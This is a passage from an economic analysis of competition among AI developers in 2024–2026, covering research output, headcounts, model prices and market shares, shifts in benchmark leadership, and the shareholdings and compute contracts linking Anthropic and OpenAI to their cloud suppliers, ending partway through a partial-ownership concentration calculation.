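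Paper and citation counts give a misleading picture of who leads AI development. Universities produced 68% of the AI papers published in 2024 whose authors' affiliations were known, and industry 11.5%. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024, not counting papers written jointly with other sectors. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest AI developers, are not among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI names as leading sources of highly cited work.

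Secrecy probably explains much of the fall, although these rankings can shift as citations accumulate. Companies' papers used to do well by this standard. *Who is leading in AI?* cites earlier research that found articles with a company author received about twice as many citations as others.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody outside the labs can judge the value of their unpublished research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and it added one paper to that year's count. If a lab made an equally useful discovery now and kept it secret, no count would change. The lab's next model might be better, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the discovery or extra compute had improved it.

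The time other developers take to catch up is a rough measure of what the secrets are worth. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. So whatever the closed labs knew about building such models had not held other developers back for long. But the comparison leaves out the labs' unreleased systems, and some of the delay must come from differences in compute.

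The secrecy is also weak evidence against the consortium idea. Firms that were pooling their research would have no reason to hide training methods from one another, and leaving those methods out of a public report hides them from rivals as well as the public. But the firms could still be sharing the details privately, and publication records wouldn't show it.

### How many people, and what they do

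OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300 around the end of 2023, according to The Information. Anthropic grew to about 940 by the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's share-sale filing. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026.

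Google DeepMind had far more staff than OpenAI or Anthropic when Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* appeared in 2025, but it has been growing more slowly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts annual staff growth at 1.4 times for DeepMind, 2 times for OpenAI and 2.4 times for Anthropic. The OpenAI figures are uncertain because, since the end of 2023, market-research organisations have put its staff at about twice the number in press reports without publishing their methods.

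Even accurate headcounts would be hard to compare. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside DeepMind and may not count as AI staff. Epoch AI also studied the labs' job advertisements and found that the recent increase in hiring was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI, so a lab can double its staff without adding many people who train models.

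Staff also cost less than compute. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Some of that compute now does work that researchers used to do. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If agents take over more of the research, the distribution of chips will matter more than the distribution of people, and headcount will be a weaker measure of how much research a lab can do.

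### People who change firms

Movement from universities to companies may have slowed since the 2010s. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates went into academia rather than industry. Stanford HAI also estimates that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. Both trends would give American labs more reason to hire from one another.

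People who move between labs could make the firms more alike, because they take techniques, habits and beliefs with them. Anthropic's founders, for instance, brought their faith in scale from OpenAI. Aidan Gomez and Noam Shazeer, who both co-wrote the transformer paper, later left Google. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which also builds language models, and Shazeer started the chatbot company Character.AI before returning to Google in 2024.

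But ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not come out of the same circle of founders, yet they also build on the transformer, because Google published it. So similar methods at two labs are weak evidence that shared staff made them similar. Rapid hiring also dilutes whatever the founders had in common. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's employees have joined since the end of 2024. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates from the speed of hiring that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This doesn't mean that people leave quickly. A few leaders who know one another could still matter more than thousands of recent hires, because the leaders decide what to build.

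There is better evidence that departures create rivals. Anthropic and Musk's xAI both have roots in OpenAI and now compete with it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's May 2026 valuation was above OpenAI's for the first time, and card-payment data cited by Semafor suggest that Anthropic has been taking business customers from OpenAI.

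Most spin-offs don't get that far. Cohere had 275 employees when Anthropic had 300, but it is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for notable models in 2025. Neither is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving his job as OpenAI's chief scientist, nor Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started after leaving hers as OpenAI's technology chief. Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it could make a lot of progress before it had a model to count.

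The two effects can also occur together. An engineer who takes a technique from one lab to another makes the labs more alike and the second one a stronger competitor. An agreement between labs not to hire each other's staff would be much clearer evidence of coordination. In 2010 the US Department of Justice required Apple, Google and four other technology companies to end such agreements. These agreements reduce movement between companies, so frequent moves between the AI labs are evidence that the labs don't have one.

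## Prices, sales and turnover among the leading models

Since 2023, new developers have kept entering the market for language models, the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply, and record-setting models have soon been overtaken. This doesn't look like a market with a dominant supplier, which can usually keep its prices up and expect to hold its position for years. Yet two companies receive most of the revenue, and only three have had the best model since the start of 2025.

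### Entry and prices

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453.

Many of these models are far from the best, so the brief also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier". For each month, it scores the available text models on a weighted index of common benchmarks (standard tests) and compares the scores with price per token. Tokens are the short pieces of text that providers count to measure use. A model is on the frontier if no other model offers the same quality or better for less. Suppose one model scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, another scores 50 and costs $2, and a third scores 45 and costs $3. The $10 and $2 models are on the frontier, but the $3 model isn't, because the $2 model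 is better and cheaper.

The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in about three years, and each tends to stay there for only a few months. A company can reach the frontier by selling the cheapest model of modest quality, so these figures are weaker evidence about the race to AGI than they might seem. The brief still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

The OECD's price index also adjusts for quality. If a developer replaces a model with a better one at the same price per token, the quality-adjusted price falls. The index covers models that customers use through the cloud, and it fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

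Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a far larger drop, with the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 costing about a thousandth as much after two years. The two results are compatible because the thousandfold drop is for one fixed and by now rather low level of ability, while the OECD's index covers the whole market. The price customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, apparently because they kept moving to better models.

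The study's main data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which app developers send requests to hundreds of models. The researchers scraped its public usage statistics and checked many of their results against customer records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft, and a third also works for Amazon.

The number of developers with a model on OpenRouter nearly doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85. But 75 of the 85 made open models, and the number of closed-model developers had stayed at 10 since April. So almost all the newcomers made open models, and most of the price competition was among open models too. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, and some models had more than 20 hosts. An open model cost about 90% less than a closed one with the same benchmark score.

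Closed developers compete mainly on quality. They tend to keep a model's launch price for its whole life and to charge about the same for its successor. These sellers kept giving customers a better product for the same money, which a cartel would have little reason to do, although steady prices among a few sellers can be a sign of tacit coordination.

Leading developers can sometimes charge more for their top models. In September 2026 OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used so many fewer tokens that coding tasks cost about as much as before, and less than half as much as with Anthropic's equally good Claude Fable 5. The OECD warns that a customer's bill can also rise while the price per token falls, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots.

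### What customers use

Usage on OpenRouter shifted quickly in 2025. Anthropic accounted for half of all tokens early in the year, and Google for just over 40% by midyear. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model. The ten most popular models in December, none of which had existed in February, accounted for about 60% of use.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, though. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that it handles just under 1% of all paid use of language models. Its customers are disproportionately startups, nearly half of its use is for programming, and people choose it partly because it makes switching between models easy. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating its market shares as global ones. They also found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month,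 and that most of the others used a single model for over 90% of their work. These firms may still switch when a better model comes out.

Market shares also depend on whether one counts tokens or dollars. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies used through OpenRouter, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to estimates by Bloomberg and GuruFocus cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. If those models cost a tenth as much per token as the American ones, they would account for only about 13% of the spending.

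Data from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, suggest a much smaller shift. Ramp tracks what its customers spend on AI subscriptions and tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of the businesses that bought any AI were paying for platforms that serve open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. This is a share of customers, not of spending, and it would not include a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

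### Where the money goes

Revenue is much more concentrated than use on OpenRouter. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. The research firm Exponential View estimated about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June, which would give the two companies about 60% of the total.

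That percentage is probably too high. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full payment as its revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part the provider passes on. The underlying figures also come largely from press reports. For Google, Epoch AI has had to estimate revenue by comparing Gemini's web and app traffic with that of ChatGPT and Claude.

The Information regularly adds up the revenue of 34 leading AI startups. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports a count in which Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the total. That was 4.5 percentage points more than six months earlier, and Anthropic alone had about half of the total, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. These shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,000, but the count leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta. Measured against Exponential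 View's industry total, the two companies contribute about 1,900 points, just above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Putting Anthropic's accounts on the same basis as OpenAI's might bring the figure below that threshold.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, far behind OpenAI's, but had overtaken it by mid-2026. OpenAI lost its lead in about 18 months, even as the two companies' combined market share grew.

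Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn $11 billion a year in revenue, about a tenth of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn combined, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). ByteDance earns about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion and Z.ai $1.8 billion. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek earn about $1 billion each, and MiniMax earns $0.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out much of what AI adds to the companies' other businesses.

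The Rhodium Group's estimates, reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), differ only in giving DeepSeek half as much. The two sets are similar enough that they probably share sources, so the second does little to confirm the first.

The Chinese firms' revenue is low partly because they release the weights of so many of their models, which lets other companies host them. According to Zhang Yaqi's summary of Epoch's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August 2026 and released the weights at the same time. A day later, 12 other companies were hosting the model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model grew. Zhang also reports that only about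 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

Revenue therefore understates how many people use Chinese models. But it is a fair guide to how much their developers can spend on the next generation, unless investors make up the difference. Investors seem willing to do so. By Rhodium's figures, they value DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue, compared with 21 times for Anthropic.

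### How often the lead changes hands

No single benchmark can rank models for long, because the best ones eventually get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, adapts a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different exams. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

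σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so a computer can work out which abilities and difficulties best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and everything else follows from that.

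OpenAI led at the start of 2025 with o1. The table shows each later change of leader. Its sources are Epoch AI's list of record-setting models up to June 2026 and, for September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Date | Model that took the lead | Developer | ECI score | How long the developer led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 145 | 16 days |
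| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147 | 216 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153 | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155 | 180 days |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162 | about 12 weeks |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166 | until a tie in October |

The lead changed often, six times in under two years, but OpenAI held it for 485 of the 524 days from the start of 2025 to 9 June 2026. Google led for the other 39 days, in two spells. Meta and xAI never led, despite all their compute, though xAI came within a point of the lead in July 2025.

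The top has become more crowded since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra in October 2026, and that Google was closer to the lead than it had been since February. By November two newer models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, were at the top, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

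Some of these leads are smaller than the index's margin of error. Fable 5 took first place by 0.8 points, but the 90% interval for its score ran from 159 to 166. The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. In September, Epoch put Astra two points above Anthropic's Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis put it five points below on a different index. Epoch also scored Fable 5.1 higher than Astra on software engineering alone. The best model for a customer may therefore depend on the job, which makes it harder for any one developer to win every customer.

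Twice in 2025, OpenAI regained the lead within about three weeks of losing it to Google. This is some evidence against Romero's claim that there is no race, though the timing of the releases could be a coincidence, since a model takes much longer than three weeks to build.

### How far behind the followers are

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, did much to change American policymakers' expectation of a wide gap between American and Chinese AI. R1 was a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering, and anyone could download it. OpenAI had released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, only four months earlier. R1 scored 140 on the ECI, about three points above o1-mini and three below the full o1. DeepSeek said it had trained its models on a tiny budget. Fortune (2026) credits them with proving that Chinese developers could keep innovating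 with second-tier hardware.

R1 showed how quickly a follower could copy a new kind of model, but it didn't put DeepSeek in front. The company's August 2026 model was seven points behind the leader, and DeepSeek has had trouble staying ahead even in China. Z.ai became the favourite in June 2026 with GLM-5.2, but its shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that the gap between the US and China narrowed sharply in 2025, though the best American models stayed a step ahead.

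Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it matched the best open model with the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in just 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. On a typical day, the best open model trailed the leader by eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

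According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as quoted by Business Today (2026), instead found that the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March.

A small percentage gap in scores can still mean a meaningful delay. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, its ECI score of 157 was about 3% below the leader's 162. OpenAI had passed 157 in early March, more than four months earlier. So the Stanford and Epoch results contradict each other less than they seem to, though they come from different measures.

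Even six months may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. There is also dispute over how much of the catching up depends on distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The comparison leaves out any models that the closed labs have built but not released.

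### Models that not everyone can buy

That last omission matters more than it used to, because in 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos models only to selected companies, citing cybersecurity. OpenAI also first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, but it promised in *GPT-6 Astra* to give all paying ChatGPT users access within days, so this restriction was much milder.

Anthropic restricted access for safety reasons, but the OECD worries about the effect on competition. A bank or software company that gets the strongest model early could gain an advantage over those that have to wait, and may then find it harder to switch suppliers. The price indices and market shares would not show this, because they only cover models on general sale.

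### How concentrated inputs and a contested market coexist

A few companies own most of the chips, but the model market remains contested because developers can rent them. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached the top by renting. A shortage of compute keeps most newcomers from the frontier, but it doesn't determine the ranking of the companies already there. A better training method can be enough to put one of them ahead for a few months. Below the frontier, companies can use open-weight models without paying to train them. They need only enough chips to run a model, and can then charge less for it than its developer does, as happened to Z.ai.

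This arrangement depends on the chip owners continuing to rent to their rivals, but they could keep scarce capacity for themselves or give favoured partners better terms. The OECD points out that control of such bottlenecks has eroded competition before, in search engines and social media. It also thinks that energy shocks and tighter financing would favour companies with their own data centres. Business customers could also find it harder to switch once agents are built into their IT systems and trusted with their data.

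Faster progress at the top could have the same effect, even if followers copied just as quickly. The ECI frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a follower six months behind trails by about 7 points. If AI systems helped their developers double that pace, the same delay would leave the follower 14 points behind. If a lead helps a firm pull further ahead, the market could tip towards that firm, and falling prices for last year's models would do little to prevent it.

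Free models could also become scarce. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate commercial agreement. According to a Reuters report cited by Zhang, Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting the model. If other Chinese developers do the same, they will have more money for training, but their models will hold down prices less.

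## Shareholdings, compute contracts and shared revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies that own part of them. Some of these companies also resell the two developers' models for a fee while selling their own. Anthropic had to publish many of the terms of its deals when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. For OpenAI, the best evidence comes from Microsoft's accounts and the companies' own announcements.

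### Anthropic's suppliers as owners

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the share sale, according to the final prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, values Amazon's holding at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion at the offer price. The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion.

These shares carry no votes, except where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as otherwise almost identical to ordinary shares. When Amazon or another holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting shares. The founders and a trust control most decisions at Anthropic.

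Amazon's financial interest is larger than 14.6% because it also holds loans that can convert into shares. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%. The loans can convert only while Amazon owns no more than 12% of the company. Amazon can waive this cap but chose not to for the offering. Lichtenberg doesn't explain how Amazon's stake came to exceed the cap.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in a $26 billion private sale held alongside the public one. The other buyers were Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that five of the seven buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of the money on conditions that Anthropic no longer has to meet.

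Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The minimums total $276.2 billion, but Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so a late data centre delays payment.

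Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. The prospectus puts these sales at 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% from January to September 2026. Selling Claude gives the cloud companies what Anthropic calls "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Google could in principle see what a bank pays for Claude before quoting the same bank a price for Gemini.

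Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It says they might prioritize compute for themselves or for other developers they have invested in, and might learn things that help them compete. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that any partner has done this. Zinner finds that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, but likewise finds no sign that a supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

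The published contracts are also incomplete, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the capacity milestones attached to Amazon's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared an earlier version of the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found 18 ties, only four of which were named by both sides. Alphabet's filings refer to Anthropic as "a private company". A prospectus's related-party section covers holders of voting shares, so it leaves out Amazon's and Google's stakes. Outsiders can establish that the firms are closely tied, but they can't learn every condition attached to the money.

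### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft used to have a nearly exclusive claim on OpenAI's technology, and it has given up most of that claim in two steps. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of OpenAI's reorganised business (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and in exchange Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute contracts, which had let it match a rival supplier's offer.

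According to the same announcement, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with others, which implies that the earlier contract had prevented this. A promise not to compete in building AGI is much closer to the consortium idea than a shareholding is, and here it covered one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. Microsoft formed its superintelligence team the following month. If it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared AGI, it still had to keep its models below a compute threshold, which was well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

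The second change came in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs to 2032, was no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. The press report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20%. These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The definition of AGI therefore affects much less money than it did when OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights by declaring that the company had reached AGI.

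Even in its looser form, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI involves more sharing of technology than the others. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models in its own products, including those that compete with ChatGPT. Amazon and Google resell Claude, but the published terms don't give them a comparable licence to build on it.

According to Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, the company owned about 25% of OpenAI after OpenAI issued new shares to others. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI that year, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the following quarter alone, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an estimate in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.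 Microsoft therefore has strong reasons to keep OpenAI solvent, even while its own lab tries to replace OpenAI's models.

### Investors on both sides

Sequoia Capital's list of finalists paired Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Later deals linked Microsoft to Anthropic and Amazon to OpenAI. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, $35 billion of which depended on further conditions, and that Nvidia would invest $30 billion. Nvidia had earlier signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

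OpenAI's purchases from Amazon grew along with the investment. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $38 billion of cloud services, and later added $100 billion over eight years. Amazon told investors that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of its Trainium chips, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts.

| Supplier | Developer | Supplier's stake | Purchases agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
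| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting | At least $110.0bn by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | At least $121.3bn by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Total size undisclosed | At least $44.9bn by May 2033 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 25% | A further $250bn, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50bn agreed, part of it conditional | $138bn, under two agreements |

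The amounts in the last column are not all equally firm. Anthropic's are minimums with published terms, while OpenAI's come from announcements.

Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's data-centre capacity over terms running into 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. SpaceX has no history of backing Anthropic, and its xAI division sells Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, has also criticised the other labs for years. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, which bought SpaceX shares in 2015 and already owns more AI compute than anyone else.

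Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is easier to leave than its cloud contracts. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore take a large amount of compute away from a rival within months. It would lose a lot of revenue by doing so, since Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. The arrangement looks more like SpaceX renting out spare capacity than a joint project. It is also good evidence that dislike between the companies' leaders doesn't stop them from doing business.

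### When a supplier's investment returns as sales

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on the maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything, and in effect it has swapped chips for shares. If investors read the sales as a sign of demand, they may bid up both companies, which makes the next investment easier to justify. Critics call this circular financing. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* applies the term to Microsoft, which funds its largest AI customer.

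Suppliers have long financed some of their customers. Carmakers lend people money to buy cars, and this rarely raises suspicion because most borrowers repay from their wages. Around 2000, Lucent and other telecoms equipment makers lost both money and customers after lending to new network operators that never found enough subscribers. The loans had made demand look stronger than it was.

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is the clearest case among the AI deals of vendor finance, where a supplier extends credit to its customer. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes instead of cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt each quarter and that Anthropic can't draw the money as cash. Broadcom books the rent in the meantime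 and bears the risk that Anthropic can't pay later.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested less in an AI developer than that developer has paid or promised to pay them. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of its $13.0 billion commitment to OpenAI over seven years. It took in about twice that amount from OpenAI in the last of those years alone, so at least half of that year's revenue from OpenAI must have come from OpenAI's customers or its other investors. Amazon has invested roughly $18 billion in Anthropic, about a sixth of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Google has invested about $33 billion, just over a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Google.

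By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It had spent little of its backers' money, and sales of Claude covered most of its costs. So its compute suppliers had, up to then, mainly been making ordinary sales to a customer with its own income, and the strong version of the circular-financing charge doesn't fit those sales.

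The future purchases are more doubtful. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, with $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. If revenue stops growing, Anthropic will have to pay with the money that suppliers and other investors gave it, which will make the deals look much more circular.

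Some financing also rewards the developer for buying more compute from the investor. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, which become available as Anthropic meets targets for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon. A bank wouldn't normally lend on those terms, since it doesn't benefit from the borrower using a particular company's chips.

The suppliers' profits now depend on the developers' valuations as well as their purchases. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its investments (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026, *Amazon postQ*). At the end of September it valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion. Anthropic valued part of those holdings, the convertible loans, at $15.7 billion less than Amazon did on the same day. By either valuation, the holdings were worth more than Amazon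 will receive from the minimum contract over ten years, even before subtracting the cost of supplying the compute. Amazon is therefore unlikely to want Anthropic to fail, even if that would help its own Nova models.

### What the FTC staff found

Before the prospectus, the most detailed evidence came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents. In January 2024, when Lina Khan was chair, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In January 2025, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which used the replies to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic.

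The staff could read the companies' confidential contracts, but had to describe many terms in general language to protect business secrets. They found that, besides a claim on profits, the partnerships gave the cloud companies rights to be consulted, some control over the developers' decisions, and some exclusivity, such as limits on a developer's dealings with other cloud companies. The developers also had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud services.

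Depending on the deal, the cloud company could also receive intellectual property, financial figures and model performance reports from the developer. Developers received discounted compute and help from the cloud companies' engineers, and the two sides worked together on chips. The staff worried that a cloud company might use what it learned to improve its own models, that developers would find it costly to switch cloud providers, and that other firms would have less access to compute and skilled engineers.

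This is stronger evidence of shared interests than a list of shareholdings, because it covers how the partners dealt with each other. But the report didn't find that any company had broken the law, and it didn't measure whether prices, quality or the pace of research had changed. It also treated each partnership separately, and close ties between Google and Anthropic don't show that Google and Microsoft coordinate.

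Some of the terms, especially Microsoft's exclusivity, are now out of date, but the ownership stakes have grown much larger. Khan told Axios in November 2026 that these stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

### How much a silent stake softens competition

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop adjusted the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for firms that own part of a competitor. Their modified index comes from a model in which each firm decides how much to sell. A large firm has more reason to limit its sales, because the resulting higher price applies to everything it still sells. Each firm's mark-up is therefore proportional to its market share, and averaging the mark-ups across the market gives the sum of squared shares.

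Now let Google own 13.4% of Anthropic without any say in its decisions. A higher price helps Google on its own sales and, to the extent of 13.4%, on Anthropic's. It behaves as if its market share were slightly larger. Shares of sales are not available for all five labs, so take their shares of compute instead, 25.8% for Google DeepMind and 19.4% for Anthropic. Google then acts like a firm with a share of

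25.8 + 0.134 × 19.4 ≈ 28.4.

Its term in the index rises from 25.8 × 25.8 to 25.8 × 28.4. The increase is the stake multiplied by both market shares:

0.134 × 25.8 × 19.4 ≈ 67 points.

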